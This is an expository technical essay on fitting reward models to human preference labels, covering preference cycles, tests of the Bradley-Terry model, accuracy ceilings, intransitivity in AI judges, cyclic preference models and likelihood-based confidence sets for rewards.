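Suppose a reward only has to score A above B whenever more than half of people prefer A to B. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

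A cycle rules out a reward, because it would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. If we start at any output and keep moving to one that beats the current one, we never return to an earlier output. Since there are finitely many outputs, we must reach one that nothing beats. We give this output the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting scores agree with every majority.

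If people have compared every pair, checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, we can skip B to get a shorter cycle and repeat the argument. The check can fail when comparisons are missing. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the four outputs form a cycle, but no group of three does if nobody has compared A with C or B with D.

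A group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three outputs A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox.

The thirty answers about A, B and C could have the same origin. If 40% of people hold the first ranking and 30% hold each of the others, then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, exactly the observed shares. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities, which total 200% here, could total more only if some people contradicted themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that a single AI model's choices may form cycles because its answers mix several coherent orderings.

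Liu, Long and colleagues argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. For three outputs, they varied the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. For larger numbers, they assume that each of $m$ people, with $m$ at least 3, independently draws a strict ranking of $n$ outputs. In one version every ranking is equally likely. In another, the Luce model, each output has a positive weight, and a person builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining outputs with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

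$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it quickly approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows.

Their assumptions support a narrower claim than their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person ranks output $i$ above output $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of output $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log \lambda_i$, so using these scores as the reward gives exactly the right probabilities for the population from which the $m$ people come.

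The cycles appear because a fixed number of people vote on more and more outputs. Many of these outputs are almost equally good, so the votes between them are close to random. For example, three people with random rankings produce a cycle among three given outputs with probability 1/18. Ten outputs contain 120 groups of three, so they would produce 6.7 such cycles on average. The theorem is an obstacle to matching the majority votes of one small panel. It also means that a cycle in the panel's votes is weak evidence against a reward that fits the wider population's preferences.

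### Getting the probabilities right

Even without a cycle, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that the condition for a coherent ranking is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A must beat C at least half the time. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the log odds of A beating C to equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the ranking is coherent as long as A beats C at least half the time, but the model fits only if A beats C about 84% of the time.

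| A beats C | Some reward ranks the majorities | Some noise curve gives the probabilities | Bradley-Terry gives the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 55% | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | No | No | No |

A beats C 55% of the time, which is less often than it beats B, even though its reward must exceed C's by more than it exceeds B's. No model in which the win rate rises with the reward gap can produce these win rates.

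At 75%, the reward may be fine and only the logistic curve wrong. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the data. The method alternates between fitting scores for a given curve and finding the best non-decreasing curve for those scores. Each round fits the training data at least as well as the one before, though it may not reach the best overall solution. The method could improve predictions and rankings in football, baseball and tennis data. Yamasaki didn't test it on preference labels for AI outputs, where a flexible curve would need more data than a fixed one.

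When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fitted reward can also rank two groups of outputs in the opposite order from the average log odds between them, which are a natural summary of the preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with two outputs in each group. The average log odds favour the first group, mainly because one of its outputs beats one output in the second group 98% of the time, but the best-fitting reward gives the second group a higher average score. If the model were correct, log odds would equal reward gaps, so the two averages would agree. The fit instead depends on win totals, and a 98% win rate adds much less to these than to the average log odds.

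### Measuring the misfit in the thirty answers

One simple measure is the smallest number of labels that a ranking can contradict. For the thirty answers, the minimum is 12, reached by the ranking A > B > C, while the other five rankings contradict between 14 and 18. Only two of those 12 contradictions are due to the cycle. The other 10 arise because people disagreed about every pair, so even choosing the winner of each pair separately would contradict 3, 3 and 4 labels. The minimum is also hard to compute for many outputs, since 20 outputs have more than $10^{18}$ rankings and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

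Another approach splits the log odds into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs around in a cycle. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log odds that people choose $i$ over $j$. Then

$$\ell_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j c_{ij} = 0 \text{ for each output } i.$$

If people have compared every pair, $s_i$ is the average of output $i$'s log odds against all the outputs, with its log odds against itself counted as zero. The remainder, $c_{ij}$, is the cyclic part.

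| Pair | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up. The squared log odds sum to 1.60, and the cyclic part makes up 1.47 of that, or 92%. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the score part as a target for estimation even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, because it is the set of scores closest to the log odds.

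A cyclic part does not always mean that the majorities form a cycle. With three outputs, they do so only if the cyclic part is larger than every score gap that points against it. Here the only such gap is A's lead of 0.29 over C, which is smaller than the cyclic part of 0.70, so the majorities do form a cycle. A large cyclic share can also come from noise alone. If $K$ outputs were equally good and people compared every pair equally often, random error would put about $(K-2)/K$ of the squared size in the cyclic part on average, which is a third for three outputs and 80% for ten.

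A likelihood-ratio test does allow for chance. It compares the best Bradley-Terry fit, whose log-likelihood is −20.66, with a model that gives each pair its own probability. The second model simply reproduces the observed shares and has a log-likelihood of −18.95. Twice the difference is 3.4. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to

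$$\text{compared pairs} - (\text{outputs} - 1).$$

Here that is $3 - 2 = 1$, which gives a p-value of about 0.06, so a test at the 5% level doesn't reject the model.

For the same observed shares, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so 100 comparisons per pair would give a statistic of about 34, with a p-value below one in a hundred million. If the observed shares were the true probabilities, a test with ten comparisons per pair would reject the model slightly less than half the time. An 80% chance of rejecting it would require about 23 comparisons per pair.

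Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model doesn't establish a cycle, because label flips at a single rate or a different noise curve also stop the log odds from adding up. To establish a cycle, each of the three majorities must be convincing by itself, since reversing any of them would break it. The weakest is C's 6 to 4 win over A. Coin tosses would give C at least six wins in ten about 38% of the time, but at least 60 in 100 only about 3% of the time. Ten comparisons per pair are therefore fairly suggestive evidence against the Bradley-Terry model but almost no evidence of a cycle.

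### Tests for many outputs

With many outputs, a test can combine misfits that are too small to notice in any one pair. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study $n$ outputs with $k$ comparisons per pair. They measure how far the true choice probabilities are from the nearest set that a Bradley-Terry model could produce, and ask how large this distance must be for a test to detect it reliably, even in the worst case. When people compare every pair, this critical threshold is of the order

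$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

The distance is roughly a typical error per pair. With 100 outputs and ten comparisons per pair, the threshold is about 3 percentage points, up to a constant factor. This is smaller than the standard error for a single pair, about 16 points, because the test combines 4,950 pairs. Makur and Singh also prove that no test can improve on this rate. Their test also works when some pairs are never compared, provided the comparisons link the outputs well enough, with no bottleneck between groups of outputs. The theory doesn't give an explicit cutoff for rejecting the model, so in their experiments they set one by permutation testing, which rearranges the data to estimate what values would occur by chance.

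They also show that a departure of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ can make the estimated ranking differ from the Borda count. When there are only a few comparisons per pair, this is about the size of the smallest misfit that any test can detect, so a misfit that changes the ranking may be barely detectable. They estimate scores with a spectral method. Maximum likelihood would still give the Borda ranking if people compared every pair equally often.

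Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for comparisons with numerical answers, such as the margin of victory in a match. They fit scores by least squares and add up the squared misses:

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(\bar Y_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\right)^2.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, $\bar Y_{ij}$ is their average result, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the fitted score of $i$. A value of $R$ too large to come from random error alone is evidence of a cyclic part.

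The usual alternative is a test that Kendall and Smith published in 1940, which counts cycles of three. Singh and Davidov compared it with their own test in a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part built from only two groups of three. Singh and Davidov's test detected the misfit 82% of the time, while Kendall and Smith's detected it 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Thirty items contain 4,060 groups of three, so a few genuine cycles make little difference to a count that also includes accidental ones. A version of Kendall and Smith's test that used the numerical results detected the misfit 50% of the time.

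A researcher who knows which groups contain cycles can detect them more often with a targeted F-test than with Singh and Davidov's general test. In a simulation with weak cycles in three groups, an F-test aimed at exactly those groups detected them 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test. But when the researcher aimed the F-test at the wrong groups, it detected strong cycles only 35% of the time, while the general test detected them almost always.

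The chance of detecting a cycle also depends on how the comparisons are distributed across pairs. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had at most five. When the cycle lay among the heavily compared pairs, adding up the misses for all pairs detected it 11% of the time, while adding up the misses for the heavily compared pairs alone detected it 68% of the time. This suggests that someone collecting preference labels could test for cycles by repeating the comparisons within a few chosen groups of three, without relabelling the whole dataset.

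The test can't detect a misfit if the comparisons contain no closed loop, because the scores then fit the average results perfectly and $R$ is always zero. For large sets of items, it also can't detect cycles if the number of cyclic groups grows more slowly than the number of items.

Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the score model in all nine, with p-values below 0.001 in eight. But the teams involved in cycles changed a lot between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. A model that had learned one season's cycles would therefore predict the next season's poorly.

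For preference labels, which are choices rather than numbers, Singh and Davidov propose a Bradley-Terry version of their statistic that compares observed choice shares with predicted ones. They report that it worked in early experiments but don't consider it fully satisfactory, because it ignores the special form of the random error in yes-or-no data. Developing better tests for this case is still an open problem.

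### Why preference datasets rarely allow a test

These tests need repeated comparisons or closed loops, and preference datasets for language models usually contain neither. A typical dataset has two answers and one label per prompt. By the formula above, each prompt then has one compared pair and one free gap, which leaves no degrees of freedom. Comparing four answers in a chain also leaves none. Comparing all six pairs would leave three, but if the labels come from a single ranking, as they did for InstructGPT, they can't form a cycle.

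A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can fail to fit the labels even when each prompt has only one pair. But this failure could mean the network is too limited to represent the right reward, and a large enough network will fit the labels anyway.

Having only one label per pair also makes it hard to tell misfit from noise. Singh and Davidov's test can tell them apart only if the researcher already knows how large the random errors are, or which items are likely to be in cycles.

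Single labels often form cycles by accident. Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward is exactly right and three outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0. People choose the better output 73% of the time for neighbouring pairs and 88% of the time for the outer pair. If each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle with probability

$$0.73 \times 0.73 \times 0.12 + 0.27 \times 0.27 \times 0.88 \approx 0.13.$$

The two terms are the probabilities of a cycle in each direction, and they are equal apart from rounding. This holds for any Bradley-Terry scores, which suggests a way to test the model with only one label per pair. A researcher could have the same three AI systems answer many prompts, collect an independent label for each of the three pairs, and count the cycles in each direction. If the model is right, the two directions should be equally common, however the scores vary from prompt to prompt. An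 imbalance wouldn't prove that preferences are cyclic, because flips or a different noise curve could also cause it.

### Why accuracy is no substitute

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts labels they held back from training. Even the true reward can't predict choices that people make at random, so low accuracy doesn't show that no reward fits the labels.

Let $p$ be the probability that people choose the first output of a pair. A model that predicts the first output is right with probability $p$, and one that predicts the second is right with probability $1-p$. The best possible accuracy is therefore

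$$\text{average of } \max(p,\,1-p) \text{ over the pairs}.$$

If people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward fits perfectly and its accuracy is 75%. The same reward would have 95% accuracy on a dataset of easy comparisons and 55% on a dataset of close ones.

High accuracy doesn't show that a reward fits, either. Suppose A beats C only 55% of the time. No rising noise curve fits these probabilities, but the ranking A > B > C picks the more popular output in every pair, so it reaches the maximum accuracy of 65%. A cycle does keep accuracy below the maximum. If the shares in the thirty answers were the true probabilities, the maximum would be 67%, and the best ranking would reach 60%. But a developer who sees 60% can't tell whether a cycle is keeping accuracy below a higher maximum or 60% is the maximum.

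To locate the ceiling, one needs repeated labels, and even these only give a range. If two independent labels for the same pair agree with average probability $a$, the ceiling is between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}.$$

*ELSPR* (2025) cites agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7%. As with the experts who judged research reports, the ceiling depends on where the disagreement falls. It would be about 66% if disagreement is confined to evenly split pairs, and about 78% if it is spread equally over all pairs. A reward model with 66% accuracy on such data might therefore be at the ceiling or 12 percentage points below it.

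Developers can check calibration by grouping pairs by predicted probability and comparing the predictions with how often people choose each output. This check needs only one label per pair. It can reveal a noise curve that is wrong on average, but it can miss cycles entirely. In the Condorcet paradox, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the order of the outputs within each pair is random, people will choose the first one 50% of the time, and the model will look perfectly calibrated even though each of its predictions is off by 17 points.

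### Cycles in recent preference data

Recent studies of cycles have mostly measured them in AI judges rather than people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, tested several AI judges for cycles. GPT-4o violated transitivity at a rate of 4.7%, Llama 4 at 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 15.3%. The paper points out that having three answers to a question is necessary for such a test but not sufficient. If B beats both A and C, there can be no cycle, whichever of A and C wins.

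By comparison, labels chosen by coin toss would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, or in half of those where the first two choices form a chain. The judges were more consistent than that. But a valid Bradley-Terry reward with one noisy label per pair would also produce cycles at about the judges' rates, as in the 13% example, so rates of 5% to 15% don't show that the judges' preferences are truly cyclic.

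*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over many prompts to compare whole AI models. It found no cycles between models, although some judgments on individual prompts were inconsistent. Inconsistency increased as the models became closer in performance. Both findings fit the idea that many cycles are noise, since random errors are most common on close calls and averaging reduces them. They also fit the possibility that the cycles are genuine but point in different directions on different prompts, so they cancel out when averaged.

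The order in which answers are shown can also create cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle whenever the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) therefore varied the order when testing Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Human annotators may also favor the first answer, so tests on people need the same precaution.

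*ELSPR* treats cycles as defects. It represents the judgments on a set of answers as a tournament, removes the judgments that make the overall preferences inconsistent, and trains another AI judge on the rest. This makes sense if the cycles come from careless judging. But if they come from several coherent points of view, the filtering removes some of the evidence for them, and the remaining data will appear to support a single ranking even if there was none to begin with.

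### Models that allow cycles

A developer can also stop requiring a single score for each answer. The most flexible option is a network that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent any set of choice probabilities, but ranking $K$ answers this way takes about $K^2$ evaluations, instead of the $K$ needed when each answer is scored separately.

The General Preference Model needs less computation because it encodes each answer only once, as a vector $v$. The log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are $v_i^\top W v_j$, where the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the two answers flips the sign. In two dimensions, one can picture the answers as points on a circle, with each answer beating those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle, but no fourth point on the circle can beat all three because they don't fit within half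 a turn.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats all of its members. They therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic term:

$$\ell_{ij} = r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

A high enough $r$ lets an answer beat every member of any cycle. In a test on artificial preferences where three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all, the combined model learned the pattern faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycles.

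They also trained all three kinds of model on a public preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. For the models with vectors, the table gives the result for the better of two vector sizes.

| Preference model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
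| Reward plus cyclic term | 57.63% | 70.95% |

Allowing cycles made a difference on Llama only after the researchers added the reward back. The combined model led the best alternative by only 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. Changes to design details moved the results by similar amounts. For example, removing a constraint on vector length raised one Llama result from 70.67% to 71.25%.

RewardBench 2 also gives little information about cycles. Its task is to separate good answers from bad ones, and the right scores would be enough to answer every question correctly, so an improvement on it may come from a more flexible model. Huang, Li and colleagues also found that the average of their vectors was far from zero, which suggests that the "cyclic" term had absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

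Without a single score, it is less clear what a language model should learn to produce. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a mixture of answers that no other strategy beats on average. If the shares in the thirty comparisons were the true probabilities, the solution would give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. A model trained to maximise the fitted reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, would always give A, which loses to C 60% of the time. The mixture avoids that weakness, but it gives C, the answer with the fewest wins, twice as often as B.

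Some cycles don't require a mixture of answers. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, winning between 51% and 53% of the choices. They prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single answer exactly when one answer beats all the others. A cycle among inferior answers therefore doesn't matter if the aim is to find the best one.

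Allowing arbitrary preferences also takes more data. A reward for 100 answers has 99 independent gaps to estimate, while a model that allows any pattern of preferences has 4,950 probabilities. With one label per pair, a developer can estimate these probabilities only by assuming that people have similar preferences about similar answers. Having so few labels also makes it hard to check whether the extra flexibility was needed.

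## Confidence sets built from the likelihood

Even when a test finds nothing wrong with the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward is only the best match to one batch of labels, and another batch would give a different fit. A confidence set is a set of rewards, computed from the labels by a fixed rule, that shows how far the fit could be from the true reward. If the rule has 95% coverage and researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their sets would contain the true reward.

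### An ellipsoid around the fitted reward

In the thirty answers about A, B and C, the fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.13. How uncertain this estimate is depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If small changes to the scores make the observed labels much less likely, the labels determine the scores precisely. The information matrix $J$ measures this curvature. Each comparison between $i$ and $j$ contributes $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, so the ten between A and B contribute $10 \times 0.533 \times 0.467$, or 2.489. The ten between B and C contribute the same amount, and the ten between A and C contribute 2.456. With B's score fixed at 0, the matrix for the scores of A and C and its inverse are

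$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4.945 & -2.456 \\ -2.456 & 4.945 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.268 & 0.133 \\ 0.133 & 0.268 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $J$ corresponds to one output and is the total information from the comparisons that included it. The inverse of $J$ gives the approximate variances and covariance of the two estimated scores. The estimated gap between A and B therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.268}$, or 0.52, and its 95% interval is 0.13 ± 1.02. Over this interval, the share of the time people would pick A ranges from 29% to 76%.

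For a linear reward with $d$ weights, let $z_i$ be the difference in features between the two outputs in comparison $i$, and let $p_i$ be the fitted probability of choosing the first. The information matrix and the confidence set are

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \big\{\eta : (\eta-\hat\eta)^\top J\,(\eta-\hat\eta) \le c\big\},$$

where $\hat\eta$ is the fitted weight vector and $c$ is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. This set is an ellipsoid centred on the fit. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in directions that they rarely tested. For two outputs whose features differ by $z$, the rewards in the ellipsoid give gaps within $\sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{z^\top J^{-1} z}$ of the fitted gap.

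The multiplier $\sqrt c$ grows with the number of weights. It is 1.96 for a single gap chosen in advance, 2.45 for two weights, and about 65 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. A set that covers all 4,096 weights at once therefore gives each gap an interval about 33 times as wide as an interval built for that gap alone.

These formulas are approximations that improve as labels accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version that holds for any number of labels. They assume that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the weight vector has length at most $B$, so no reward gap exceeds $2LB$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $z_i z_i^\top$ over the labels, and write $\lVert v\rVert_M$ for $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights $\eta^*$ satisfy

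$$\lVert \hat\eta - \eta^* \rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the set bounded in directions that no comparison tested. When each output has its own score and a chain of comparisons links them all, $\lambda$ can be zero. (The statement of the lemma has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof uses $2LB$, the largest possible gap.)

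The constant $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest gap allowed. The bound in effect treats every comparison as if it had that gap, so it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Raising the largest gap from 2 to 4 makes the radius about 6 times as large, and keeping the original precision would take 35 times as many labels. Raising it from 2 to 10 makes the radius about 2,300 times as large and would take more than 5 million times as many labels. The matrix $J$ avoids most of this increase by using each comparison's own $p_i(1-p_i)$. Zhu and colleagues give no value for $C$, so a developer can use the bound to see how uncertainty grows but not to compute the set.

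Both versions assume that the labels are independent, which is false when a developer splits one person's ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose that nine outputs are equally good and a labeler ranks them at random. Each output is equally likely to win any number of its eight comparisons, from 0 to 8, so its number of wins has a variance of 6.67. If the comparisons were independent, the variance would be 2. Treating the 36 pairs as independent therefore makes every interval too narrow by a factor of 1.8. Zhu and colleagues derive the correct variance, assuming that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. They also show that, with many labels, fitting the rankings directly is at least as precise as fitting the pairs.

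### A bad choice from the best-fitting reward

The ellipsoid also helps a developer choose between outputs. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four outputs, three features, and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Output | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare outputs 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and outputs 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Only that one comparison gives any information about the first feature. Output 2 is one point worse than output 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model the label has a 27% chance of favouring it. When it does, the fit makes the first feature's weight as large as the limits allow, and outputs 1 and 2 appear to be the best. Picking the output with the highest fitted reward then loses at least one point compared with picking output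 4. Averaged over all possible labels, the loss stays above 0.1 no matter how large $n$ is.

A pessimistic choice avoids this by scoring each output at the lowest reward that any member of the confidence set assigns to it, then picking the output with the highest score. The scores of outputs 1 and 2 stay very low because only one comparison tested the first feature. Output 4 depends only on the second feature, which $n-1$ comparisons tested, so its score approaches 0.1 as $n$ grows. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

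The argument works for any set that contains the true reward. The chosen output's true reward is at least its worst-case reward, which is at least the worst-case reward of the best output. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best output's true reward and its worst-case reward. This means the labels need to provide enough evidence that the best output is good, without determining how bad each of the others is. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor. They also see the penalty for drifting in InstructGPT's training as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the language model close to outputs that resemble the data.

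This theory covers rewards that are linear in fixed features. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, as in a neural network, the bound of Zhu and colleagues has an extra term that does not shrink as the number of labels grows.

### Keeping every reward that fits almost as well

A more general set needs no ellipsoid. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a class of candidate rewards $\mathcal G$, such as all the rewards that a given network can represent. They keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the best:

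$$\mathcal R = \big\{ r \in \mathcal G : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \big\}.$$

How large the slack must be depends on the size of the class. Suppose that there are $M$ candidates, including the true reward $r^*$. For any candidate $r$, divide the probability that $r$ gives to the observed labels by the probability that $r^*$ gives them. Averaged over the labels that $r^*$ could produce, this ratio is exactly 1, because the probabilities under $r^*$ cancel and those under $r$ add up to 1. A ratio that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. The chance that any of the $M$ candidates does so is therefore at most $\delta$. Since the best-fitting reward is one of these candidates, a slack of

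$$\zeta = \log(M/\delta)$$

keeps the true reward in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and 95% coverage, the slack is 16.8.

Most useful classes contain infinitely many rewards. Zhan and colleagues group rewards whose predicted choice probabilities agree to within $1/n$, and use the number of groups as $M$. The slack is then an unspecified constant times $\log(M/\delta)$. For a linear reward, $\log M$ is at most of the order $d\log(BLn)$.

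This slack can be too large for the set to be useful. With 4,096 features, 100,000 labels and $BL = 10$, it is about 57,000, ignoring constants. A constant reward, which scores every output equally, has a log-likelihood of about −69,000, while a good fit that gives the observed answers a typical probability of 60% has one of about −51,000. The difference of 18,000 is well within the slack, so the set still includes the constant reward. Standard large-sample theory gives a much smaller slack of half the chi-squared value $c$, or about 2,100, but it requires far more labels than weights.

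Near the peak, the log-likelihood is almost quadratic, so a slack of $c/2$ gives almost the same set as the ellipsoid. The two sets differ when the labels are lopsided. If A beats B ten times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so an ellipsoid has no centre. With a slack of 1.92, the large-sample value for a single gap, the likelihood set contains every gap above about 1.55. Its 95% coverage is approximate with only ten answers, but it correctly has a lower limit and no upper limit.

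Zhan and colleagues then look for the policy, meaning the way of choosing outputs, with the best worst case over the set. They subtract the average reward of a reference policy, because comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, and choose

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[r]\big).$$

They recommend using one of the two sources of the compared outputs as the reference. The chosen policy is then at least as good as that source whenever the confidence set contains the true reward.

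How it compares with some better target policy depends on what the data cover. For each candidate $r$, let $\Delta_r(y,y')$ be the true gap between two outputs minus the gap under $r$. The coverage coefficient is

$$K = \max_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{target},\,\text{ref}}\,[\Delta_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,[\Delta_r(y_1,y_2)^2]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the candidate's average error about the target's lead over the reference, and the denominator is its typical error on the pairs that people compared. A large $K$ means that a reward could predict the labels well and still be badly wrong about the target policy. The chosen policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times

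$$K\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, just as $1/\gamma$ does. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the class and the noise model to be correct.

Coverage is hard to achieve for long answers. In the worst case, $K^2$ is as large as the greatest ratio of a complete answer's probability under the target to its probability in the data. Even if each word is at most twice as likely under the target as in the data, this ratio can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for a 100-word answer. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is not enough in general, even when the reward is a sum over steps. A restricted class of rewards can have a much smaller $K$, because what people say about one answer then determines the scores of many others.

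Finding the policy with the best worst case is also computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest instead training a policy and a reward against each other. The reward changes to lower the policy's score relative to the reference's, with a penalty for fitting the labels badly, and the policy changes to raise its score.

### Labels gathered one at a time

The usual 95% coverage applies to an interval computed once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. A researcher who checks the interval after every label and stops as soon as it excludes zero will eventually wrongly conclude that people prefer one of two equally good outputs. A similar problem arises when earlier labels determine which pairs people compare next. Zhu and colleagues briefly suggest such a scheme, in which people next compare the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons covered least.

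Confidence sets that are valid at all times solve this problem, because with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true reward belongs to every set in the sequence, however long the researcher continues. The argument for a finite class extends to this case almost unchanged. The likelihood ratio between a candidate and the true reward behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, in that its expected value after the next label equals its current value. This holds even when earlier labels determined the next question. The probability that the ratio ever reaches $M/\delta$ is at most $\delta/M$, so a slack of $\log(M/\delta)$ works at every sample size at once, whereas the smaller large-sample slack does not guarantee this.

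### Estimating the annotators as well

All these sets assume that every annotator is equally noisy. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable different kinds of people are together with the reward. Let $u$ describe an annotator, for example by age and education. The probability of choosing $y_1$ is

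$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\rho(u)\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big),$$

where $\rho(u)$ is the annotator's rationality. A larger $\rho$ means fewer mistakes, and a negative one means that the person tends to pick the worse answer. Both $r$ and $\rho$ are linear in their features. Fixing one coefficient in $\rho$ at 1 sets the scale of the reward, which the labels can't separate from rationality.

The two parts multiply each other, so the likelihood can have several peaks. The algorithm improves the reward weights and the rationality weights in turn, and Liu, Lu and Sun prove that it finds the right values if it starts close enough to them. The 95% interval for a reward is then

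$$\hat r(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top\big(J_{\eta\eta} - J_{\eta\rho}J_{\rho\rho}^{-1}J_{\rho\eta}\big)^{-1}\phi(x,y)}.$$

Here $J_{\eta\eta}$ is the information about the reward weights, $J_{\rho\rho}$ is the information about the rationality weights, and $J_{\eta\rho}$ measures how closely the effect of changing one set of weights resembles the effect of changing the other. The subtraction widens the interval to account for uncertainty about how reliable the annotators are. In simulations with three reward weights, these intervals contained the true reward 92–94% of the time with 200 labels and about 95% of the time with 600.

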